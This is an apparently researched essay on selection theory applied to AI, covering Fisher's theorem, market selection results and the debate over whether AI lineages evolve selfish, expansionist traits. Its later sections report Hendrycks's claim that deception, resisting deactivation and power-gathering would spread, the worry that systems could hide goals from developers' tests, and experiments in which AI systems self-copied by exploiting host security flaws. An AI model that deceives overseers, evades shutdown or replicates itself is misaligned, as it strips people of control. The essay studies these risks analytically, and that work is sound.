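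This answers the complaint about gene interactions, but the crowding example has no such interactions. For that example, Grafen would argue instead that selection has no foresight. It acts only on current fitnesses, so any later change in them belongs to the environment, even if selection brought it about. But a process without foresight can still cause later changes, as a dropped match can cause a fire. Selection raised the average level of reinvestment, which made growth harder for all three lineages, so selection seems to have caused the loss of 0.0642 as much as the gain of 0.0321. Birch sides with the sceptics for this reason.

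As a compromise, the philosopher Samir Okasha proposed that Fisher's term is the change due to selection acting in a constant environment. Birch observes that this works only if "environment" includes the frequencies of the genes themselves, and selection cannot act without changing those frequencies. In the crowding example, the proposal implies that fitness would rise if expansionists spread without raising the average level of expansion, which is impossible.

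The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, who did much to recover Fisher's meaning, warned against describing evolution as a process that tends to increase fitness, and thought hill-climbing metaphors "too crude". Frank defends the theorem as a law about one force, comparable to a law of physics that isolates gravity from friction. Such a law can't predict by itself where a leaf will land. In his later paper, Frank points out that economists use the same algebra to split wage gaps into two terms. One term covers differences in, say, education, and the other covers differences in what employers pay for the same education. Economists often care most about the second term, since it may reflect discrimination, whereas Fisher cared about the first. Some people find it illuminating to isolate a force in this way, while others find it misleading. Frank thinks this disagreement can't be resolved and recommends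 understanding both views.

The two sides agree on the algebra and agree that mean fitness can fall while Fisher's term is positive. So on either view, the theorem cannot show that a population of AI lineages will grow faster, or do better by any other measure, as selection proceeds.

### Putting the rest of the change back

Fisher knew that populations do not grow ever faster. Ten pages after the theorem he wrote down an equation for the total change, which Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, has revived. In slightly different letters, it is

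d*M*/d*t* = *V* − *D* − *M*/*k*

where *M* is mean fitness, *V* the genetic variance in fitness, *D* the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and *k* a constant. The last term represents crowding, which slows a growing population. If *V* and *D* stay fixed, *M* settles at *k*(*V* − *D*) and rises no further. Selection's improvements then show up as a larger population and not as higher fitness.

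Grafen replaces the fixed quantities with a model of a single trait whose best value keeps moving at speed *λ*. Write *g* for the gap between the population's average and the best value, *σ*² for the genetic variance of the trait, *μ*² for the new variance that mutation supplies per unit of time, and *τ* for how far an individual can stray from the best value before its fitness suffers much. Then

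d*M*/d*t* = *g*²*σ*²/*τ*⁴ − *λg*/*τ*² − *M*/*k* + *σ*⁴/2*τ*⁴ − *μ*²/2*τ*²

The first three terms match Fisher's. The fourth, which was unexpected, is the increase in mean fitness when selection removes individuals at both extremes of the trait without changing the trait's average. Fisher's theorem leaves this out, and Grafen, a committed defender of the theorem, concedes that Fisher's term covers only selection that pushes a trait in one direction. The last term is the loss of mean fitness when mutation spreads the population's trait values out again.

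The gap eventually settles at *λτ*/*μ* and the genetic variance at *μτ*. The first two terms then cancel, as do the last two, so mean fitness is zero. Selection keeps improving the population at a constant positive rate, but the population stays the same size.

The deteriorating environment may consist of other evolving things. Lively and Wade (2022), in *Host–parasite coevolution*, simulated 200 generations of hosts and parasites, with four genetic types of each, in which parasites did best in hosts of a matching type. Each side's adaptation was the main cause of the other side's worsening environment. At some points in the cycle, the fitness a species lost to its worsening environment exceeded what it gained from selection, so it became less fit while adapting. When they changed the parasite into a partner that helps its host, the environment's effect on fitness became positive, and could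 again be larger than the direct effect of selection.

### Adding mutation

Basener and Sanford (2017), in *The fundamental theorem of natural selection with mutations*, proposed a revised theorem in which the rate of change of mean fitness is the variance in fitness plus a term for the average effect of mutations. If most mutations are harmful, the added term is negative, and mean fitness can fall. The expansionists with faulty copying are an example of such a fall in discrete periods.

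Basener and Sanford's account of Fisher is much less reliable. They say he drew the corollary that a steady supply of mutations must make fitness increase without limit, and that he saw the theorem as a mathematical proof of Darwinian evolution. But Fisher wrote that a population's mean growth rate "cannot greatly exceed zero", in a passage that Frank quotes at length, and according to Birch he constructed his own example of a population whose mean fitness declines. The philosopher Anya Plutynski, whom Basener and Sanford quote, describes his aim as showing that Darwin's theory was compatible with Mendel's genetics, and even necessary if inheritance works as Mendel described. That aim does not require fitness to rise without limit. Basener and Sanford also say the theorem requires genes not to interact. This is true on the old reading, which took the theorem to describe the total change in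 fitness, but false on Price and Ewens's reading, which Basener and Sanford cite.

Selection does stop without new variation. In the simplest invented population, this happens when C has taken over. Whether mean fitness rises after that depends on what kinds of new lineages appear, which the theorem doesn't cover because it takes the existing variation as given.

### Does selection produce optimisers?

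All of this concerns averages over a population, whereas biologists who study animal behaviour usually assume that each animal acts as if it were trying to maximise its own fitness. Grafen has spent more than two decades trying to give this assumption a mathematical basis, in a project he calls Formal Darwinism. It is the closest thing in biology to a theorem that selection yields optimal agents. The power-seeking theorems mostly assume an optimal agent and derive what it will do, so a result of this kind could, in principle, supply the earlier step of showing that selection produces such agents.

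Birch describes one half of Grafen's project as the Price equation. The other half, borrowed from economics, consists of a set of available strategies and a quantity that the individual acts as if it were maximising, namely its expected number of offspring relative to the population average. Grafen proves four links between the two halves.

1. If every individual is using the best available strategy, selection has no differences to act on, and no available alternative would spread.
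2. If all are equally short of the best, selection still has no differences to act on, but some available alternative would spread if it appeared.
3. If individuals differ in how well they do, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with that success.
4. If selection has no differences to act on and no available alternative would spread, every individual is using the best available strategy.

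The original population of A, B and C, without crowding, illustrates these links. At the start the lineages differ, so the third link applies. Once only C is left, the first applies if no lineage can reinvest more than half. If a lineage could reinvest 60 per cent but none yet does, the second applies instead.

The proofs assume no mutation, fair inheritance, and the same problem for all individuals. The original version also assumed that an individual's success did not depend on what others did. Grafen later allowed for social behaviour by replacing an individual's own offspring with its inclusive fitness, which leaves out others' effects on the individual and adds the individual's effects on others, weighted by how closely they are related. Frequency dependence has proved harder to include, but Gardner and the biologist John Welch have suggested treating the present mix of strategies as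 part of the environment, so the best strategy can change with every generation.

The links are valid, but they do not show that a population will reach an optimum, or stay at one. In the earlier example, everyone has one copy of the sickle-cell-like variant and is as fit as possible, so by Grafen's criteria there is no scope for selection. A generation later, a quarter of the population is almost certain to leave no descendants. The population then settles in a state that fails his criteria, because people with no copy and people with two copies persist. Grafen himself has drawn attention to such cases and admits that they cast doubt on what the links mean.

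Birch adds that the links also hold when populations cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and never get closer to an optimum. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, similarly point out that the links hold however small the set of available strategies is. Anyone who expects well-designed animals is therefore assuming that nature offers plenty of variation, which the links give no reason to believe. Okasha and Paternotte think the links are better used as axioms, conditions that any acceptable definition of fitness should satisfy. They also doubt that the view of individuals as maximisers will extend to games, since the replicator equation does not always lead to an equilibrium.

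### Four things that "maximises fitness" can mean

Much of the confusion comes from treating several claims as one. Birch distinguishes four, by whether they concern the population's mean fitness or the individual's own success, and whether they concern where evolution stops or which way it moves. Two of the cases above show how much these claims differ.

| Claim | Three lineages with crowding | Sickle-cell-like variant |
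|---|---|---|
| MAX-A: a population is stable exactly when its mean fitness is at a maximum | Fails: it ends at the lowest possible mean | Holds |
| MAX-B: selection moves a population towards higher mean fitness | Fails | Holds, once mating is random |
| MAX-C: a population is stable exactly when every individual is doing the best it can for itself | Holds, given what the others do | Fails |
| MAX-D: selection moves a population towards that state | Holds | Fails |

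Birch argues in a companion paper, *Fitness maximization*, that none of the four claims entails any other and that none is true in general. The crowding example is a social dilemma, in which each lineage does best for itself by reinvesting heavily and all of them suffer as a result. Selection arguments about AI need something like MAX-D, the claim that lineages which do better for themselves will displace the rest. They don't need MAX-A or MAX-B, so the failure of Fisher's theorem to guarantee rising mean fitness is no objection to them. That failure does count against inferring that whatever wins such a contest must be good for the population.

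MAX-C has the best prospects, at least over long periods. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops, set by the details of its genetics, before a final one. Given enough time, mutations should remove genetic obstacles, for example by producing a variant that protects against malaria in one copy and does no harm in two. The final stop is then a Nash equilibrium. But Birch notes that this slow process requires selection pressures to stay the same throughout. The theorists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman expect only a temporary stop in situations that have not lasted long, such as a newly colonised habitat. Markets for AI systems look much more like a new habitat than an old, settled one, because their costs, laws and rivals change within months.

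Birch advises biologists to stop looking for a universal law of maximisation and instead find the conditions under which selection produces the best available trait. Biologists can often start from a trait that is close to optimal and infer the conditions that must have held while it evolved. Someone forecasting AI has no finished outcome to start from, so they would have to establish the conditions first.

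## Which theorems show competition favouring patience and accumulation?

Economists have long studied who ends up with the wealth when people or firms differ in how much they save and how well they predict, a question close to the one selection arguments raise about AI. In the 1950s Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued informally that competition would weed out firms that failed to maximise profits, whatever their managers were trying to do. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call the general idea the market selection hypothesis. They and others have turned parts of it into theorems with explicit premises, and have found economies in which it fails.

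### Wealth shares and the replicator equation

Suppose traders bet repeatedly on uncertain events by buying securities that each pay out only if one particular outcome occurs. A trader's discount factor *β* is the weight it gives to satisfaction one period later, so a high *β* means patience. A trader with logarithmic utility values every doubling of its consumption equally. Its best plan is to consume a fraction 1 − *β* of its wealth each period and reinvest the rest, divided among the securities in proportion to how likely it thinks each outcome is.

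When outcome *s* occurs, those who bet on it divide everything that anyone invested, in proportion to their stakes. A trader with wealth share *x* that gave *s* a probability of *p*(*s*) has a stake proportional to *xβp*(*s*), so its new share is

*x*′ = *xβp*(*s*) / Σ *xβp*(*s*)

where the sum covers all traders. This is the replicator equation in discrete periods, with *βp*(*s*) as fitness. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, derives it for traders with equal discount factors and stresses that nobody in the model imitates anyone or reproduces. Trade alone moves the wealth.

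A trader's discount factor here is also the fraction of its wealth that it reinvests, the same trait as in the invented lineages A, B and C. The link between reinvestment and growth was an assumption in those examples, but in the economists' models it follows from what people want and what they can trade.

### The most patient household

The oldest result of this kind began as a conjecture by Frank Ramsey, who ended a 1928 paper on saving by predicting that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version in which the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

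Suppose one household will postpone spending for a return of 2 per cent a year and the others require at least 4 per cent. Each extra unit of capital in the economy earns less than the one before. While the return is above 2 per cent, the patient household has a reason to keep saving, which adds capital and pushes the return down. The economy can settle only when the return, after wear and tear, is 2 per cent. At that return the other households prefer to spend their capital until they have none.

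In *On Ramsey's conjecture*, Mitra and Sorger (2013) assume that households live forever, foresee all future prices and are too small to influence them. They also assume that one household is strictly the most patient, that nobody can borrow, and that every household has the same constant supply of labour to sell. In the end, the impatient households have only their wages, so what the model predicts for them depends on labour keeping its value.

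Becker showed that this division of wealth is the only steady state, but an economy may not reach it when time passes in discrete steps. For discrete time, economists have proved only that, under standard assumptions, each of the less patient households runs out of capital again and again. In some examples capital cycles or moves chaotically, and in one even the most patient household repeatedly has none. Mitra and Sorger proved the full conjecture for continuous time, which Ramsey had used. The most patient household owns all the capital from some finite date onwards, and the economy then converges to Becker's steady state.

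The borrowing limit matters too. Without it, impatient households can borrow against their future wages to consume more now. Truman Bewley proved in 1982 that in such an economy the consumption of all but the most patient households eventually falls to zero.

### Patience and accuracy with complete markets

Ramsey's households face no uncertainty, so only patience separates them. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, allowed for uncertainty and for people with different beliefs about it. They proved that if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives.

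For repeated independent events, such as tosses of a coin, each trader has a survival index:

survival index = log *β* − Σ *π*(*s*) log(*π*(*s*)/*p*(*s*))

Here *π*(*s*) is the true probability of outcome *s* and *p*(*s*) is the trader's estimate. The sum, known as relative entropy, is zero if the estimates are right and positive otherwise. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning its consumption tends to zero.

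When traders have the same beliefs, only differences in patience change their relative consumption over time. If two traders with logarithmic utility have discount factors of 0.98 and 0.96, the ratio of the more patient trader's consumption to the other's grows by a factor of 0.98/0.96 each period, and by (0.98/0.96)¹⁰⁰, or about 7.9, over 100 periods. If they start with equal consumption, the more patient trader then has 89 per cent of the total.

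Differences in patience can also make up for errors. The table applies the index to bets on a fair coin.

| Trader | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | log *β* | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, accurate | 0.98 | 50% | −0.0202 | 0 | −0.0202 |
| Patient, somewhat wrong | 0.98 | 60% | −0.0202 | 0.0204 | −0.0406 |
| Impatient, accurate | 0.96 | 50% | −0.0408 | 0 | −0.0408 |
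| Patient, very wrong | 0.98 | 65% | −0.0202 | 0.0472 | −0.0674 |

If the first trader is present, it displaces the other three. Otherwise, the patient trader who thinks heads will come up 60 per cent of the time eventually displaces the accurate but impatient one, and the price of a bet on heads then settles at the wrong value.

Attitudes to risk do not appear in the index, which is surprising, since they affect how people bet. The reason lies in how people trade. Write *u*′(*c*) for marginal utility, the value to a trader of a little more consumption when it already has *c*. In complete markets, traders *i* and *j* exchange claims until

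*u*′(*c*ᵢ)/*u*′(*c*ⱼ) = constant × (*β*ⱼ/*β*ᵢ)^*t* × (probability *j* gave to events so far)/(probability *i* gave to them)

The marginal utilities of *i* and *j* come from their own utility functions, but the right-hand side contains no utility function. If the right-hand side grows without limit, *i*'s marginal utility must too, because total consumption is bounded and *j* cannot consume enough to bring its own marginal utility down to zero. With the utility functions Blume and Easley allow, this happens only if *i*'s consumption falls to zero.

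Risk attitudes still affect how fast the ratio grows. If both traders in the first example disliked uneven consumption twice as strongly, the ratio would grow by a factor of 2.8 in 100 periods instead of 7.9.

In the theorem, wealth passes to patient traders through voluntary trade. An impatient trader sells its claims on the distant future because it would rather consume now, and by its own standards it gains from the sale. The theorem does not cover what a lineage could take by force.

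### Ties, and rivals that learn

When two traders share the highest index, their shares of wealth may never settle. Suppose both are equally patient, but one thinks a fair coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and the other thinks 40 per cent. With logarithmic utility, each head multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. The logarithm of this ratio follows a random walk, so each trader will own almost everything at some times and almost nothing at others. Blume and Easley count both as survivors because each trader's share keeps recovering. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a survivor's share must eventually stay above some fixed level, so neither trader qualifies.

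A trader with a top index may not survive even in the weaker sense. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, show that if more than three outcomes are possible, a trader whose beliefs lie between those of equally fit rivals can vanish.

Even when all traders end up with correct beliefs, how much each had to learn can affect which of them survive. Suppose two equally patient traders update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, but one has to estimate an additional unknown quantity. Both learn the truth, but the one with more to estimate still vanishes because its early forecasts were worse. The odds in favour of the simpler learner grow slowly, roughly as the square root of time.

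### When the whole economy grows

The marginal utility argument requires total consumption to stay within fixed bounds. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, list overly rapid growth among the reasons market selection can fail. The requirement of bounded consumption is awkward for AI, since selection arguments usually involve fast expansion.

For a common family of utility functions, a number *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person gets richer. Logarithmic utility has *γ* = 1. If total consumption grows at a steady logarithmic rate *g*, the 2008 survey's formula amounts to ranking traders by

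log *β* − relative entropy − *γg*

A trader with a high *γ* who expects to be richer later cares little about adding to that wealth, so it consumes more now. For example, if one accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.98 and a *γ* of 2, and another has a discount factor of 0.96 and a *γ* of 1, the first wins in an economy of constant size. The second wins once growth exceeds about 2.1 per cent per period, despite its lower discount factor. Blume and Easley point out that the same would happen in a world without any risk, so calling *γ* "risk aversion" is misleading here. The outcome depends on how willing a trader is to postpone consumption, which the discount factor only partly determines.

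### Bets that nobody can make

Complete markets are a demanding assumption. Blume and Easley give an example without them, in which two traders with equal patience and the same utility function can invest in only one asset, which always doubles their money. One trader knows this, and the other expects the asset to triple it.

Given their preferences, the accurate trader saves a quarter of its wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths. Both earn the same actual return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by a factor of 1.5 each period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2 per cent of their combined wealth after ten periods. It would bet against the optimist's forecast if it could, but no security exists for doing so.

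The example contradicts the claim that markets favour accurate beliefs, but it does much less damage to the claim that competition favours accumulation, because the optimist wins by saving more. Dindo (2019), in *Survival in speculative markets*, draws a related distinction for complete markets by using "effective" discount factors, which reflect when people actually choose to consume. Patience as an attitude is a less reliable guide to survival. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay constructed an incomplete market in which a patient trader with correct beliefs is driven out.

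### Separating patience from caution

The standard theory uses one number, *γ*, for both dislike of risk and dislike of consumption that varies over time. Recursive preferences, developed by the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin among others, use a separate number for each. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, studied two agents who have identical preferences of this kind but disagree about how fast the economy will grow. Even with complete markets, the agent with worse beliefs can survive or take over.

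QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture on these results, separates three effects of optimism. An optimistic agent holds more of the risky asset and so earns more of the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk. Its wealth also fluctuates more, which slows compound growth. Expecting high returns also makes it save more if it is fairly willing to shift consumption over time, and less if it is not. Under the standard theory, these effects combine so that only the accuracy of beliefs matters, but this need not hold with recursive preferences.

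In one of QuantEcon's cases, the optimist overestimates growth by half a percentage point per period, and both agents are fairly willing to shift consumption over time. The outcome depends on how much they dislike risk.

| Risk aversion | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.39 | Either agent may take over, depending on luck |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | The accurate agent takes over |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | Both survive |
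| Above 10.7 | The optimist takes over |

Borovička finds that the less accurate agent survives or dominates for broad ranges of plausible parameter values. The theorem about complete markets therefore depends on a restriction on preferences that economists adopted largely for convenience. There is no particular reason to expect AI systems to satisfy that restriction.

Selection can be very slow even where the standard theory applies. In another of QuantEcon's examples, one agent is right about growth and the other overestimates it by 0.2 percentage points. The accurate agent is certain to win eventually, but after 200 periods there is still a 24 per cent chance that the other agent is ahead.

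### Why average growth picks the wrong winner

Borovička's second effect, that volatility lowers long-run growth, arises in any contest where growth compounds. A lineage that grows by a factor of 1.8 in one period and halves in the next has an average growth factor of 1.15, but it ends up 10 per cent smaller than it started, because 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Suppose a bold lineage grows by 1.8 with probability 0.7 and shrinks to 0.5 with probability 0.3, independently each period. Its average growth factor is 0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.41. A steady lineage always grows by 1.3. To compare them over many periods one has to multiply growth factors, which means adding their logarithms. By the law of large numbers, the average of those logarithms approaches its expected value, the long-run growth rate:

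0.7 × log 1.8 + 0.3 × log 0.5 = 0.204

This corresponds to compound growth of 1.23 per period, so the steady lineage wins. After 100 periods, the bold lineage has only about a 16 per cent chance of being larger, and in a typical history it is about 1/360 the size of the steady one. Averaged over all possible histories, it is about 3,400 times as large, because a few very lucky histories dominate the average. Lo and Zhao's model of AI populations ranks lineages by the long-run rate for the same reason.

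Selection can therefore work against the most aggressive expansion, but it does not favour maximum caution either. Suppose a lineage divides its resources between the two strategies and restores the same split at the start of each period.

| Share in the bold strategy | Good period | Bad period | Average growth | Compound growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.300 |
| 36% | 1.48 | 1.01 | 1.34 | 1.320 |
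| 100% | 1.80 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.226 |

The best division puts about 36 per cent into the bold strategy, as the Kelly criterion recommends. Blume and Easley's 1992 theorem, reported in their *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), extends this to markets in which the traders' own bets set the odds. If one trader's rule for saving and investing gives its wealth share the highest expected logarithmic growth in all circumstances, that trader eventually owns everything. Some rational investors do not follow such a rule and can lose out to others whose behaviour no consistent preferences would explain.

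This seems to conflict with the later theorem, in which risk attitudes don't affect long-run survival. A trader who departs from the Kelly rule falls behind if it saves the same fraction as its rivals. In the later theorem, however, a single utility function determines both how each trader saves and how it bets, and the change in saving offsets the effect of the bets on survival.

### Luck that copies share

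The bold lineage lost because all its resources did well or badly together. If the luck of each unit of compute, including newly bought units, were independent, a large bold lineage would grow by a factor close to 1.41 every period and overtake the steady one. The calculation that applies to AI depends on the hazard. A flaw in a model's weights or a court order could stop every copy at once, while breakdowns at separate data centres would largely average out.

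Having many bold lineages is not enough. J. Bradford De Long and colleagues argued in 1991 that overconfident investors could thrive as a group even if each was likely to fail, since a lucky few would grow fast enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley reply in their survey that this argument takes the number of investors to infinity before considering the long run. A thousand bold lineages that never pool their resources might well lead for some time. But each eventually compounds at 1.23, and so does their total. A lineage compounding at 1.3 eventually overtakes them, because their number is fixed while the gap between the two rates keeps compounding.

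Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed that firms that maximise profits for their owners can be certain to fail eventually. In their model, a firm's earnings fluctuate and its owners decide how much to withdraw as dividends. The policy that maximises the expected discounted value of those dividends limits the reserves left in the firm. However high the limit, a run of losses long enough to exhaust the reserves will eventually occur. Firms that follow other policies have some chance of lasting forever. If new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, almost all the firms that survive for a long time will be ones that did not maximise profits.

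## Do AI systems form a population that evolves by natural selection?

The economists' models define who the traders are, what they are like and how their wealth grows. Anyone who wants to apply similar mathematics to AI first has to establish that AI systems form a suitable population. Biologists have a standard test for this, which AI development passes fairly easily, but so do dog breeding and some populations that never change.

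### Three conditions, and populations that meet them without evolving

The test comes from Richard Lewontin, the geneticist who introduced the term "dynamic sufficiency". In his 1980 version, a population evolves by natural selection if

1. its members vary,
2. offspring tend to resemble their parents in the respects that vary, and
3. different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that a population can meet all three conditions without any change in the average value of a trait. In one example, three individuals have a height of 1 and three have a height of 2. One tall individual has seven offspring and everyone else has one. On average, tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and their offspring are taller. But the seven offspring have an average height of only 1.57,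 whereas the other two tall individuals pass on their full height. Average height is therefore 1.5 in both generations.

In the Price equation for this population, a selection term of +0.25 cancels a transmission term of −0.25. The terms could also cancel if users copied one expansionist AI model many times but made the copies less expansionist, and made few copies of the expansionist models they left unaltered.

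A population can also stay the same when selection favours the middle of a range. Suppose mid-sized AI models sell best, but their developers turn some of them into smaller and larger versions. The mix of sizes can then stay the same indefinitely, even though small models mostly have small successors and large models mostly have large ones.

The test can also fail in the other direction. Suppose every model in two families is replaced by exactly two successors, but a generation lasts one year in the first family and two years in the second. No model has more successors than any other, so the third condition fails. Yet the first family doubles every year, while the second grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. If the families start at the same size, the first is 32 times as large as the second after ten years.

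Godfrey-Smith concludes that no short formula can both predict change and cover every case. His own summary, which does not aim to predict, defines evolution by natural selection as change due to heritable variation that causes different rates of reproduction. The word "rates" covers the example of the two families, and "causes" excludes luck and traits that merely accompany the one that matters. This definition classifies changes that have already happened. Predicting whether a trait will spread still requires the growth and copying rules of a dynamically sufficient model.

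### Hendrycks's case

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. For the first condition, he expects many different AI agents, partly because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. He thinks the second condition holds as long as each generation of AI copies, learns from or is influenced by earlier ones. Even a model trained from scratch counts, because developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments. The third condition holds because people will adopt and copy some systems more than others. He concludes that natural selection among AIs is "assured" and that the only open question is how intense it will be.

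Being useful helps a system spread, but Hendrycks thinks that merely appearing useful, resisting deactivation and gathering power will help too. For example, a company might tell its AI agent not to get caught breaking the law, while a competitor tells its agent never to break the law. The first agent has more options, so it will generally do better.

Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they spread a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. A program that takes over someone's job will often meet this definition. In an appendix, he points out that an agent that keeps all its resources may do worse than one that uses some to create other agents, so selfishness in this sense does not imply hoarding. The trait he expects to spread is therefore closer to the reinvestment of lineage C than to a single agent's accumulation of power.

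Hendrycks uses the Price equation to extend Darwinian reasoning beyond biology and to justify Lewontin's conditions. He also cites it to show that evolution requires only similarity between successive versions, not exact copying. The equation does not require even similarity, because its transmission term accounts for any difference between predecessors and successors. It also does not show that deception or power-seeking helps a lineage grow, and Hendrycks relies on his account of competition for that claim.

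His appendix gives a stricter version of the conditions, following Godfrey-Smith. The trait must be partly responsible for differences in how much information individuals leave behind, and successors must retain it "without developmental bias", meaning that they don't systematically depart from their predecessors in one direction. The second condition is much harder for AI to meet, because developers use training to push successors in a chosen direction.

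### Breeding

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that dog breeding meets them too. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks establishes natural selection in a broad sense, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, which nobody guides. By their criterion, AI systems are domesticated as long as people control which ones reproduce.

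Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He argues that competition forces people's choices, so when a developer selects an AI system for being competitive, this may as well be called natural selection. Competition does limit what developers can choose, but it can also force them to choose safety. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which compete for passengers who care about crashes. Security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than an aeroplane and is harder to inspect, so it may be harder to regulate. They also stress that domesticated AI systems need not be safe, since an army could breed them to be as lethal as possible.

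A harder problem for the domestication view is that an AI system might understand what people are selecting for and hide its undesirable traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish system would do this, so the objection is circular. This is a good answer to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but selection can also spread traits it did not create. If training happened to produce a few systems with hidden goals, and these did well in tests, developers would copy them too.

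Boudry and Friederich also use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, in which a population can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, copying is accurate but not perfect, small changes to an individual usually make small differences to its fitness, and success depends on the individual's own characteristics. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply without mutating.

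AI development differs from clear cases of natural selection. Developers often make large changes at once, and they borrow ideas from many competitors, so lines of descent mix. Success may also depend on things other than the system itself. In Hendrycks's own example of software evolution, the web browser, Internet Explorer had an advantage because Microsoft prevented users from removing it. An AI assistant that comes with every phone could likewise spread widely whatever its traits.

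A marginal population can still have a large selection term in the Price equation, but it is less likely to evolve complicated adaptations through many small improvements, as animals evolved their survival instincts.

### Could AI go feral?

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance no longer applies if AI systems "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this may happen soon. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without people directing it.

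Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes critics who doubt that comparing AI development to animal domestication is reassuring. They object that farmers selected animals for traits such as fur colour and milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animals, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which does. They also point out that nobody controls the whole breeding process. A company might select for docility, but downstream platforms might then select for keeping users engaged or getting past filters.

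Boudry answers that many breeders with different aims are still breeders, and that their variety makes it less likely that all AI will end up selfish. He adds that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. The first reply is reasonable, but the second is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting security flaws in the computers that hosted them. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability to self-copy, but it removes one obstacle to an ecosystem scenario.

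Boudry himself thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral one day, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently. Both sides of the debate accept that a failed attempt to eradicate such systems would favour those hardest to eradicate, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Steels and his colleagues are alarmed at how fast AI could evolve. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI could inherit traits acquired during use and could improve by design without waiting for random mutations. Both belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. They could make AI change very quickly even if every lineage grew at the same rate, but the direction would then depend on whoever or whatever designed the changes.

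### Why companies make poor organisms

Copying is a more basic problem if the competitors are companies rather than AI systems. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) used the Price equation to argue that companies hardly evolve. They compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies, but much of a company's character comes from its top managers, who cannot be copied. If every spin-off keeps half of what distinguishes its parent from the average company, a great-great-grandchild keeps only a sixteenth of what distinguished the original. Selection more than a few generations ago therefore has almost no effect on what companies are like now.

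DNA is copied so accurately that a gene with a 3 per cent advantage has time to spread through a population, which takes 768 generations in Yudkowsky's example. Another gene that depends on the first can then spread, and complex adaptations accumulate in this way. Yudkowsky thinks human planning accounts for nearly all of the complicated features of companies, although bankruptcy does weed out incompetent ones.

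An AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, have the opposite problem, because perfect copies do not vary. Hintze's experiments already showed this problem, and Yudkowsky describes it for tiny self-copying machines with encrypted instructions, which any error would scramble.

A reader replied in the comments that selection can have dramatic effects without building anything complex. If one of the machines lost the circuit that stops it from replicating, that single mutation would be enough for its descendants to multiply out of control.

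Yudkowsky gives good reason to doubt that companies will evolve intricate survival instincts, but not to doubt that the most expansionist of today's companies could outgrow the others. Spending a larger share of profits on growth does not require an elaborate adaptation, and some companies already do it. A company can also gain share by getting bigger, without having offspring, and it may keep its character for decades as it grows.

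### Family trees of real models

Evidence about inheritance among AI models comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that others can download and modify. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on the site and uses records of which model came from which to draw family trees. One tree starts with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. Only two of the IBM model's 18 direct descendants had descendants of their own.

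Laufer and colleagues looked only at fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further. They measured resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, such as licence, languages and task. Models in the same family were much more alike than models paired at random, which is enough for heredity in Godfrey-Smith's sense.

Surprisingly, sibling models resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If mutations were random, we would expect the opposite, because two siblings differ by two separate sets of changes, while a parent and child differ by only one. The likely explanation is that siblings tend to change in the same way. For example, if a parent works in many languages and two developers each turn it into an English-only model, the two children match each other in this respect but not the parent.

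Individual traits showed the same pattern of directed change.

| Trait | How often parent and child differ | Main direction of change |
|---|---|---|
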